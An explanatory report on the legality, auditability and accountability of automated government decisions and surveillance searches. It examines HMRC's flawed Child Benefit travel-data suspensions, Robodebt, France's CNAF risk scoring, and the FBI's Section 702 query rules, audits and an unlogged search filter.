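# Surveillance, auditability and AI in public institutions: can automated decisions be made transparent and bounded by law?

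## What automated government decisions are, and what would make them accountable

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially shapes an official decision about a person. Governments use them to grant benefits, flag possibly fraudulent claims, sort visa applications and search surveillance data. The Public Law Project, a UK legal charity, keeps a register of the tools it has found in government, and its *Public law litigation in the automated state* puts the total at 55 as of 2025. The true number is probably higher, because outsiders can only list tools they have heard of.

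Child Benefit, a weekly payment to about 6.9 million UK families, provides an example. Simon Pilbrow took his wife and two children to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew home to Heathrow. Two years later, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, wrote to tell him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his payments, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. The Detail also reported, in *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, that another parent lost her payments over a flight she never checked in for, because she was in hospital with sepsis.

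The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Parliament's spending watchdog, traces how this came about. HMRC wanted to find people who had moved abroad and kept claiming. In a 2024 pilot, it sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with the passenger information that airlines supply before a flight and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. Both departments knew that the data had flaws. Passenger information includes people who booked but stayed at home, and flight data miss anyone who returns by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border. So experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed anyone who still had a job in the UK, which eliminated 12% of the matches.

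When HMRC scaled the exercise up in August 2025, it had only temporary staff available. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The period the Home Office searched also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only afterwards. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, in each case when it opened an enquiry. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament that, as of late July 2026, about 14,400 of these people had been eligible all along and about 9,300 (39%) had not.

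Pilbrow needs to know which trip raised the flag, what evidence would answer it and whom to ask. A court would want to know which law let HMRC obtain the data, which law let it stop the money before hearing from the claimant, and who took the decision. The Digital Economy Act covered the data. For the suspensions, HMRC relied on a discretion in Child Benefit law to act where there appears to be a question over eligibility. An auditor needs records of every case, and HMRC's were incomplete. It could not tell the National Audit Office how many claimants had received a new 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, or how long it took on average to restore a payment. No single senior official was responsible for the exercise, and working-level staff had decided the change to the payroll check at a workshop in May 2025.

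### Kinds of system, and the official's part

HMRC also told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because its staff suspended each payment by hand, following guidance. A decision is solely automated when an agency takes it with no meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful when an official has the time, information and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. But software can also shape a decision that a person makes. Nobody would have looked at Pilbrow's claim without the travel match, so the match counts as an automated decision system even though staff suspended the payment. The Open Government Partnership's *Automated Decision-Making, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* uses the same definition, which includes hybrid systems in which algorithms carry out only part of the decision.

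It is harder to say whether HMRC's staff were meaningfully involved. They weighed the evidence once a claimant had replied. But at the point of suspension, with the payroll check removed, the flag seems to have been most of the evidence they had, and in the busiest week they opened 5,240 enquiries. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, warns that a mistake in a system's output could make a human decision based on it unlawful too, and that people tend to over-trust a system that is usually right.

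Systems also differ in how they reach an output. The oldest kind applies fixed rules written by a person, so the same input always gives the same result. The travel match works this way, flagging any apparent absence of 12 weeks. Anyone who can see such a rule can follow it, but the rule may not match the law. Australia's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations had this fault. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* is subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". A law of April 2022 required officials to use discretion before they cut or cancelled a payment. According to Information Age's *Not lawful*, the software went on cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and the officers did not exercise the discretion either. An officer therefore took part in every such cancellation without making a considered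 decision to cancel. Wong and Mitchell, in *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*, count 964 people who lost payments this way by July 2024.

To build a statistical score, analysts take past files whose outcome they know, measure which characteristics went with that outcome, and use software to weigh the same characteristics in new files. France's family-benefits agency, the CNAF, starts some checks from a risk score of this kind and others from an inconsistency in a file or a report from a third party. It describes the score as a decision aid that points its controllers to the files most likely to contain large overpayments. No legislator or official set the weights. A high score means that a family resembles others who were overpaid, which is a reason to look at the file but doesn't establish that this family was overpaid.

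Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text and generate text. In a benefits office, one might summarise a claimant's bank statements or draft the letter that refuses a claim. An agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that breaks a goal into steps and carries them out, so it could also fetch the records, open an enquiry and send the letter. Language models can produce convincing falsehoods. The Law Commission adds that a model's explanations of its own output are not necessarily reliable, which matters a good deal when an office has to justify what it did.

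### Why a public body is not like a firm

A public body needs a legal power for each thing it does, whereas a shop can use software to choose which customers get a discount as long as it stays within the general law. The best-known case of a government automating without such a power is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised welfare debts. The Law Commission lists the other requirements English public law places on a decision-maker, who must follow the right procedure, avoid bias, take account of everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and reach a reasonable or proportionate result. Where the law also requires reasons, they must be good enough for the person affected to see why the decision went as it did and whether it is open to challenge.

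A court can review all of this, though it may struggle with opaque software. In the Commission's example of a visa for a spouse, the applicant's relationship is relevant and their hair colour is not. A judge can ask an official which of these influenced the decision. With a complex model, it may be impossible to show that an irrelevant factor played no part, even if software is in other ways easier to inspect than an official's mind.

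Customers can also leave a firm. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, points out that makers of networking equipment submit to compatibility tests because nobody would buy a hotspot that works with only some devices. HMRC faces no such pressure, because a family that dislikes how it runs Child Benefit cannot take its claim elsewhere. Legal duties therefore have to put the pressure on HMRC that competition sometimes puts on firms.

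Those duties developed around human officials. The Law Commission's *14th Programme of Law Reform* (2025) says that no specific legal framework governs automated decisions by the state, that judicial review is poorly suited to examining them, and that it remains unsettled whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a given statutory function. The Commission thinks a coherent framework can reasonably be called "the most significant current challenge in public law", and has taken on a project to design one. New Zealand has a similar gap. Its justice minister has asked for a review, and the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) reports that the country has no overarching law, standards or guidance on automated decisions by government. This lack of clarity can lead some agencies into unlawful practice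 and deter others from using useful tools.

### Transparency, explanation, audit and accountability

Debates about these systems often confuse four ideas. Transparency means making information about a system or a decision available to those entitled to it. Explanation means telling one person why one decision was reached. Auditing means checking a system, its logs or its results against a stated standard. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

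Accountability therefore needs two parties. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, says that they must broadly agree on who owes an account, to whom, for what and by what standard. An organisation can be highly accountable to one group and barely accountable to another. Lechterman cites the World Bank, which researchers found highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. HMRC's exercise had a similar gap. A cross-government board approved the data sharing after looking at its legality, privacy and security, but the board had no remit over what HMRC then did to claimants. HMRC also did not mention before final approval that it was changing the payroll check.

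Kun says accountability requires a judging body, or forum, that can demand information from the agent, discuss it with the agent, and sanction the agent. Kun's model is Magna Carta, which let 25 barons confront the king of England over a wrong and use force if he gave no redress. "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability", Kun writes. Some scholars apply the word to AI itself, arguing that people can punish a program by modifying or deleting it. That seems a distraction for government decisions, because the agency holds the power and has the duty to answer for it, even when a contractor built the model. Lechterman notes an older argument to this effect, that people can be accountable for harm they are not to blame for, such as harm done by their pet or machine.

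By that test the Child Benefit case is mixed. Parliament's Treasury Committee questioned HMRC in November 2025 and criticised its approach as cavalier, as the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) records. The auditors investigated, and the Public Accounts Committee opened its own inquiry. HMRC apologised, backdated the payments it restored, accepted every recommendation and now gives claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. The financial consequences were slight, since by April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. Still, Kun holds that sanctions are meant to improve later conduct, and HMRC's conduct did improve. The weakness was that no outside body had occasion to object in May 2025, when the payroll check could still have been saved.

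In France, the CNAF published the source code of its current scoring model on 15 January 2026, well before any judgment on the scoring. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, and its allies were already challenging the scoring before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. CNAF (2026) presents the release as part of an ethical approach to the model's design. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) welcomed the release but called it insufficient. One reason, given in the group's court filing (La Quadrature du Net, 2026), is that the published code was for the version in use since that January, while the contested decision dated from the time of an earlier version, the "2018 model". The group had asked for the older code on 28 January and was still waiting for a reply when it filed. The public could therefore see how the agency scores families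 now, but the challengers still could not find out which characteristics had counted in the version they were contesting, or how heavily. The group also cites an internal CNAF study that, on its reading, admits discriminatory effects. Because the group is a party to the case, that reading needs to be tested by a court with the power to rule, and publishing code does not do this.

### An invented benefits office

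Agencies seldom publish enough figures to trace a safeguard from start to finish, so the chapters ahead share an invented example. A benefits office has 100,000 claimants, of whom 2,000 are seriously overpaid. A statistical model flags 5,000 claimants, including 1,000 of the 2,000 who are overpaid.

| | Seriously overpaid | Not seriously overpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
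| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Three measures describe how well the model does. Precision is the share of flagged people who were overpaid, here 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%. The detection rate is the share of overpaid people whom the model flags, here 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of people who were not overpaid whom the model flags, here 4,000 out of 98,000, or about 4%.

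The model leaves 96% of blameless claimants alone, but four in five of its flags are wrong, so a manager and a claimants' adviser can describe it very differently and both be truthful. Both figures follow from the same table, because blameless claimants outnumber overpaid ones by 49 to 1 and even a small share of them is a lot of people. The model is still useful, since a flagged file is ten times as likely to contain a serious overpayment as a file picked at random, where the chance is 2%. How much harm the errors do depends on what the office does with a flag. The 4,000 mistakes take up staff time if an official checks each file while payments continue, but if the office suspends payment first, 4,000 households lose income they were entitled to.

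HMRC did the second of these. Beforehand, it estimated that eligible people caught up in the exercise would make up less than 1% of recipients and would face a small administrative burden. The 14,400 eligible claimants whose payments it stopped were about 0.2% of the families who receive Child Benefit, but about six in ten of everyone whose payments it stopped. In Northern Ireland, they were 744 out of 826. These counts may slightly overstate how many people were eligible, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. HMRC's detection rate is unknown. Estimating it would require investigating a sample of the people whom the travel data did not flag.

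Better software could have prevented some of this. HMRC could have set up its system so that no payment stopped until someone had recorded a payroll check and the search period stayed at 12 months unless a named official changed it. But the staff who dropped the check in May 2025 believed they were entitled to, and people who believe that can usually get a setting changed too. Someone with authority had to be able to refuse. Which parts of lawful decision-making can an agency build into a system, and which depend on institutions?

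## How surveillance is authorised, logged and audited today

The FBI and its overseers have worked on that question for years, using both software settings and people with the authority to refuse. Their main case is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It lets US intelligence agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a warrant for each person. When an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agencies get that message too. They can then search the stored communications for the American's name, email address or phone number.

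A search of this kind, called a query, is separate from the collection that filled the database. It is the step most like work in a benefits office, because an official enters a person's details and the result may decide whether the agency investigates further.

### From the court to the stored data

Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, send certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. Each certification covers a category of intelligence, and the four current ones cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. Each comes with procedures on whom the agencies may target, how they may search the results, and what they may keep and share. An authorisation lasts up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United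 States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). The judge approves the categories and procedures but does not issue orders for individual targets.

The government is the only party to these hearings, so since 2024 the court has had to appoint at least one outside lawyer to argue other points of view, unless it finds a reason not to. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which renewed three of the certifications, names two such lawyers. The court asked them whether the agencies' procedures would still be lawful given how broadly the government read a new power to collect information about drugs. In February 2025 the court rejected the search and sharing procedures that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA had proposed for the drugs certification, because they did not properly protect information about Americans. The agencies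 rewrote them, and the court approved the new version in April.

Agency staff then choose the targets. They may not intentionally target anyone in the United States or any American anywhere, or target a foreigner abroad as a pretext for reaching someone inside the country. For each target, they select an identifier, such as an email account, and the companies must hand over its communications.

The most detailed recent account of what happens next is the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. It is a staff report because the Board had too few members to vote on it. According to the report, the NSA's rate of compliance with the targeting rules was 99.82% or higher from 2021 to 2024. The FBI receives data from only about 3% of targets, those relevant to its open national-security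 investigations. But the targeting rules do little to protect Americans whose messages are already in the database, who depend instead on the rules for queries.

### What an FBI analyst must do before a search

Suppose the FBI obtains a terrorist's phone from a battlefield abroad, and an analyst wants to know whether an American number in its contact list appears in the Section 702 data. The analyst must have passed that year's training on the query rules. The FBI's search system covers several databases at once, and the analyst has to opt in to include Section 702 data. Until the summer of 2021, the system included that data unless the user opted out, so many staff searched it without meaning to.

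The analyst then writes a justification with specific facts showing that the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. This must also be the purpose of the search, and the analyst must design it to avoid retrieving other material. Searching for a common surname alone would usually be too broad. Before September 2023, the FBI let analysts write the justification after the search, provided they had not yet read any messages. Congress now bars searches made only to find evidence of a crime, except to avert a threat to life or to meet legal duties to disclose evidence.

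A supervisor or an FBI lawyer then has to approve the search. Congress introduced this requirement in April 2024. Before then, most searches for Americans went ahead without anyone else's approval. A lawyer must approve any search for a religious figure and any batch search, in which an analyst runs many terms under one justification. Only the FBI's deputy director can approve a search for a politician or a journalist. Staff can search without approval in an emergency that threatens life.

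When the search runs, the system records the term, the date, the analyst and the justification. Each week, seven FBI auditors check every recorded search for an American. Justice Department lawyers also check them all weekly, although the law gives them 180 days. The government reports violations to the court, and the FBI must tell Congress each year what disciplinary action it has taken. An analyst who makes a careless search loses access until they have retrained, and repeated carelessness can lead to reassignment. Suspected deliberate misuse, such as looking up a romantic interest, is referred to internal investigators. Compliance also affects the bonuses and promotions of field office heads.

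In the previous chapter's terms, this arrangement has a log, an audit against a written standard, and bodies that can impose consequences. However, the FBI employs the people who approve searches and conduct the first audit, and its parent department employs the second set of auditors.

### What the published figures count

Congress and the FBI tightened these rules after serious abuse. An April 2022 opinion from the court recorded about 278,000 improper FBI searches in 2020 and early 2021. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants to require agents to get a warrant, reports in *FISA Section 702* (2026) that staff have searched for many people without good reason over the years, including protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

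The 278,000 figure counts searches, so it does not show how many people they concerned. One bad decision can also produce many violations, because reviewers treat a whole batch as noncompliant if a single term in it fails the standard. Two unjustified phone numbers in a list of fifty therefore count as fifty violations. PCLOB reports that batches produced tens of thousands of violations between 2019 and 2021.

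The yearly totals count the distinct search terms identifying Americans that the FBI used, whether or not the searches were proper. A phone number that analysts search five times counts once, and the "US person" behind a term may be a company. Each year runs from December to November.

| Year | FBI search terms for US persons | Change in the rules during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | Prior approval for searches on politicians, journalists and religious figures |
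| 2023 | 57,094 | Written justification before the search, from September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Prior approval for every search for an American, from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each use of a filtering tool now counts as a search |

The difference between 278,000 and 7,413 therefore shouldn't be read as a fall in abuse. Even totals measured on the same basis can mislead. The FBI made nearly 3.2 million searches for Americans in the first half of 2021, almost all of them in a few huge batches that one user ran to find potential American victims of a Russian cyber threat. It made about 223,000 in the second half, after it introduced the opt-in, but because of those batches the drop is not good evidence that changing the default reduced searches.

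The 2025 total was about a third higher than the 2024 one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) described the rise as slight, which is fair only in comparison with the earlier totals. Searches on politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organisations rose from 227 to 839. The FBI told PCLOB that the likely reasons were operational need and staff becoming more familiar with the rules, but it had not formally looked into why. Overseers can use published counts to decide what to ask about, though in this case their questions seem to have produced little explanation.

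Justice Department auditors found that 98.66% of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with all the rules in the year to April 2025, and 99.3% met the central standard of being properly aimed at foreign intelligence. These figures are better evidence than the older rates, which came from samples taken at perhaps 20 to 30 field offices. In one six-month period that straddled the 2024 reform, a single analyst's errors raised the sample's violation rate from 1.61% to 5.29%. Compliance rates measure only whether staff followed the FBI's rules, not whether the searches were useful or whether a judge would have allowed them.

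Checking every search is also feasible only because there are now so few. The 2025 total averages roughly 140 terms a week, while HMRC opened 5,240 Child Benefit enquiries in its busiest week. A benefits agency working at that rate would need far more auditors or have to go back to sampling.

### The filter that left no record

From 2014, one of the FBI's main systems for this data included a "participants filter". After running a search, perhaps on a foreign target's account, an analyst could use a drop-down menu or search bar to choose someone who had been in touch with the FBI's targets and see that person's communications. Choosing an American was in effect a search for that American, but the system did not require a justification or an approval, and it kept no record of the choice.

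Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter in August 2024, during a visit to a field office. In February 2025 the department decided that each use of the filter counted as a new query, and the FBI switched it off. Later that year the FBI introduced a rebuilt version that records each use and prompts the analyst to complete the required steps.

By then the original filter had been running for over ten years. Since 2018, the law had required a record of every term used to search for an American. The auditors worked from the FBI's log, which contained only what the system's designers had treated as a search. Even checking every entry could not have revealed searches that the system never logged. Making the log tamper-evident, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed, would not have helped either.

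A benefits office could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the invented office logs every file an official opens, but its software also lets staff sort the 5,000 flagged claimants by postcode and read a summary of each without opening a file. An official could pick out everyone on one housing estate, and the log would have no record of it. To prevent this, the office would have to define a loggable event by what an official can find out about a person, and check each new software feature against that definition.

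Accounts differ on how much harm the filter did. PCLOB's staff think the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter almost always showed only messages that the first search had already returned. An analyst whose first search was proper could have read them anyway. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, says the report demystifies the debate and notes that the FBI now records and restricts use of the tool as though the tool made several separate searches. The Justice Department believed that most, but not necessarily all, of the filter searches would have met the standard.

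The Brennan Center calls the episode a systemic violation of the 2024 law. In its view, the real number of searches for Americans in 2024 is unknown and probably unknowable, and nobody can take the reported rise in compliance at face value.

The Brennan Center is right about the figures. PCLOB accepts that nobody can now establish how often staff used the filter, and it describes the audits as covering searches "identified by FBI". The audited year began in April 2024, so the filter, whose use was not recorded, was available for about ten of the twelve months. The 98.66% compliance rate therefore describes only the searches that the FBI logged, though this does not mean that the true rate was low.

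PCLOB's argument about harm is stronger but incomplete. The rules on searching for Americans exist because singling one person out of a large store of messages is intrusive, even if the agency collected all of them lawfully. With the filter, an analyst could start with an ordinary search on a foreign target, which needs no prior approval, and go from there to one American's messages without giving anyone a reason. PCLOB notes that the Justice Department found nothing to show affirmatively that staff had made improper searches this way, but that is weak reassurance because the system kept no record of the filter's use.

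### Audit fatigue

PCLOB's staff also worry that the controls deter necessary searches. Justice Department officials suggested to them that the long form, the wait for a lawyer and the fear of discipline for a simple mistake put analysts off. They also cited "audit fatigue", meaning that constant checking discourages people from searching at all. FBI witnesses told the department's inspector general that colleagues might not be running searches they should, and could miss a threat as a result.

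The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied why searches fell. Staff may have stopped making pointless searches, as intended, or useful ones. They may also have found other ways to see the same messages. The Justice Department has heard that some analysts now read through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it, which is slow and would not appear in the count of queries. Until February 2025, staff could also use the participants filter instead of a formal search, though nobody knows whether its use grew as formal searches became harder.

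An overseer could test these explanations by asking experienced analysts which searches they would have made in a sample of closed investigations they had not worked on, then comparing their answers with the log. This would measure missed searches as well as improper ones. An overseer needs both measures, just as a benefits office needs both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

The existing audits are also done after the event. Congress asked for a study of whether the FBI could monitor compliance in near-real time. In May 2025, the study found that the FBI lacked the resources to deploy the technology for this within a year.

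### A lapsed law and an unpublished ruling

The dispute over filters has since widened. On 17 March 2026 the court renewed the programme's certifications in an opinion that remains secret. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the judge had also objected to tools agencies had built to help analysts process messages. According to the Brennan Center's summary of the press reports, the FBI had been using a second, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and the CIA had comparable tools. If so, the 2025 figures for all three agencies are incomplete as well. PCLOB's staff published their report a week before the *Times* story, and it covers only the procedures the court approved in 2025, so their favourable view of the first filter does not extend to the later ones.

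The public cannot check any of this. The law requires the government to declassify the FISA Court opinion within 180 days (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*). The deadline was 13 September, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which relays a report in *WIRED*. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, found that the opinion was still unpublished almost two weeks later. Two senators then gave the administration until 6 November to explain the delay. On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for the document.

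The opinion matters more because the statute behind it has expired. The House of Representatives failed to pass a short extension on 11 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and Section 702 lapsed the next day. Collection continues, however. According to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the law allows this until the court's current certification runs out, and companies must still hand over data. The certification expires in March 2027.

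In November the Attorney General and the heads of ODNI and the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to revive and extend the law. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the newly elected Congress sits. One plan is to attach renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objects that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme if its supporters waited. As of 18 November, congressional leaders had not decided whether the defence bill would include renewal.

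An expiry date is supposed to make legislators review a power before they renew it. In this case it has given Congress some leverage. But lawmakers who want to use that leverage must decide on the search rules while most of the public, and many of their colleagues, cannot read the court's latest findings about how agencies follow those rules.

### A judge before the search

The main reform critics want is a warrant requirement. Under the Brennan Center's proposal, agents would need a judge's order before reading an American's communications in the Section 702 data. Federal appeals courts have held that the agencies need no warrant to collect those communications incidentally, but the law on searching them later is less settled. In a ruling released in January 2025 in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a trial judge in New York held that the government had violated the Constitution by searching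 for a US resident's communications without a warrant.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether an interception warrant is necessary and proportionate. The warrant takes effect only once a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, has approved the decision. In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant before it is approved, but a commissioner must rule within three working days, and the warrant ends if the commissioner refuses approval.

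This double approval applies to warrants for bulk collection, and it can apply again when an agency wants to use what it has collected. Analysts generally need a further warrant, approved by both a minister and a judge, to select the content of messages to or from someone they know to be in the British Islands. An FBI analyst in the same position needs approval from an FBI supervisor or lawyer. The British rule depends on the person's location, not nationality, and does not cover data about who contacted whom and when. The judge also reviews the minister's reasoning by judicial review standards, which is a narrower check than deciding the matter afresh.

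Requiring a judge's approval would probably stop some poorly justified searches that a busy supervisor lets through. It would not have stopped analysts from using the participants filter, because they and their managers did not think of it as a search and would not have asked for permission.

### What the person affected can find out

Almost all of this checking happens without the involvement of the people whose messages the FBI has searched. The government must tell criminal defendants when it intends to use evidence from Section 702 against them, but people the FBI looks up and never charges have no general right to be told. Not knowing about a search also makes it hard to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications.

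The rules are only partly public. The government released the court's March 2025 opinion in September 2025, with many passages blacked out. According to Senator Wyden's office, more than one administration has also relied on a secret legal interpretation, related to Section 702, that directly affects Americans' privacy. Members of Congress can read about it in a classified letter. Some can also attend the court's hearings, but the Justice Department's procedures bar observers from taking notes and limit what they may tell colleagues.

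Intelligence agencies have good reason for some of this secrecy, since a target who learns of the surveillance can avoid it. A benefits office seldom has so strong a reason, and by copying the practice it would lose a valuable chance to have people correct its mistakes. Auditors can tell from a justification whether it meets the standard, but they may have no way of knowing that the phone number in it now belongs to somebody else, which the person concerned would know at once. HMRC learned that about 14,400 of its suspensions were wrong largely because it had written to the families and they could reply.

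## Establishing the legal power to automate a decision

Section 702 specifies who may search the data and for what purpose. Most benefits law has far less detail about software, because legislators wrote it with human officials in mind. An agency that wants to automate a decision therefore has to work out whether its existing powers allow it. Before building anything, it should ask whether a computer may make the decision at all, whether the law requires judgement that a fixed rule would prevent, whether the agency may use the data, and whether data protection law restricts decisions made without human involvement. One legal mistake can make thousands of decisions unlawful.

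### Who may decide, and on what basis

Statutes usually assign decisions to a named minister or official. English courts have long let civil servants act in a minister's name, but whether software may do the same is unsettled. Some statutes settle this by expressly allowing automated decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for running it. Australia's social security law lets the head of the department arrange for a program to decide, and treats the result as the head's own decision.

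Without a provision like this, it can be unclear whether anyone has made a decision. In 2018 an Australian appeal court considered a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive the interest on a taxpayer's large debt. Most of the judges held that the tax office had made no decision to waive the interest, because no official had made up their mind to do so, and that the taxpayer therefore could not rely on the letter.

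Even where the law allows a computer to decide, the decision must be suitable for automation. A program can safely apply a law that fixes the outcome once the facts are known, such as one that ends a payment on a child's birthday. Where a statute says that an official "may" act, or must judge what is reasonable, the official has to be willing to consider unusual cases, which a program that always gives the same answer cannot do. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and they involve no discretion or room for assessment. Australia's jobseeker software would have failed that test once the law began to require discretion. HMRC's power to suspend Child Benefit is also discretionary, so stopping payments to everyone on a list is open to a similar objection.

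The power to use data is separate from the power to act on it. HMRC's authority to obtain travel records could not make up for any defect in its authority to stop payments. Courts can also strike down an express power to combine data, as a Dutch court did in 2020 with the law behind SyRI, a system that pooled government records to look for fraud.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed benefit overpayments going back to 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme came about. Benefits for unemployed people and students depended on their fortnightly earnings, but the tax office supplied an annual figure. The department's software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had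 reported. If the two differed, the person received a letter asking them to disprove the discrepancy or pay, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. Their income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The average makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, or A$13,000 in all.

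To illustrate the debt this creates, suppose a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13, in work | Fortnights 14–26, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit correctly paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due according to the average | None claimed | A$50 |
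| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, and the person owes nothing.

Averaging also goes wrong for someone who stays on the benefit all year. With the same earnings, that person would be entitled to nothing in the first 13 fortnights and A$500 in each of the rest, a total of A$6,500. Averaging gives A$50 in each of the 26 fortnights, or A$1,300, which creates a false debt of A$5,200. The errors in the two halves do not cancel out, because the benefit cannot fall below zero when earnings are high.

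The method gives the right answer when earnings are steady, but they rarely were. The researcher who analysed benefit records for the Commission reported on Austaxpolicy, a tax-policy blog, that among recipients with income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit earned a stable amount through the year. More than 80% of the others had periods when their income was more than A$200 a fortnight above or below their average. Deanna Amato, who later brought the test case against the scheme, was close to the example above. She had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit for six.

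Robodebt's use of averaged income was legally flawed because the department had to be satisfied that it had overpaid a person in a particular fortnight before raising a debt, and a yearly total could not establish this. Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. A mismatch with tax records justified asking about a person's income, but Robodebt treated it as proof of overpayment unless the person could show otherwise, which might mean finding payslips from five years earlier. The provision allowing computers to make decisions did not make this lawful, because a computer had to apply the same income rules as an official.

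The department planned to review more than 850,000 possible overpayments and collect over A$1 billion. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*.

### The warnings about Robodebt

In November 2014, before the first letter went out, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, that the proposed averaging did not accord with the legislation. According to LSJ's account of the Commission's report, there is no evidence that the department passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme, though it did raise the need for new legislation in early 2015. A January brief to the human services minister, Marise Payne, mentioned that the law might have to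 change. So did a minute that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed in February, agreeing that officials should develop the proposal. The version that went to Cabinet left out both the possible need for legislation and the plan to use averaging to decide entitlement, and the Commission found it misleading.

By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 letters a week. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. The Commission found that officials from both departments set out to mislead and impede the inquiry, and that the Ombudsman's own processes had weaknesses. The Ombudsman's report did not address legality, and the scheme's defenders later cited it as an independent endorsement.

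The tribunal that heard benefit appeals also questioned averaging several times, and on 8 March 2017 it held the method unlawful. But the departments had no system for identifying such rulings, so they kept raising debts against everyone else. They stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after Amato's case in the Federal Court forced the government to admit that the debts were unlawful.

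Commissioner Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, she described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of legal foundation. Robodebt is a poor example of a technical failure because the software did what its designers intended. Any of several officials could have stopped it by insisting on an answer to a legal question that others had already answered.

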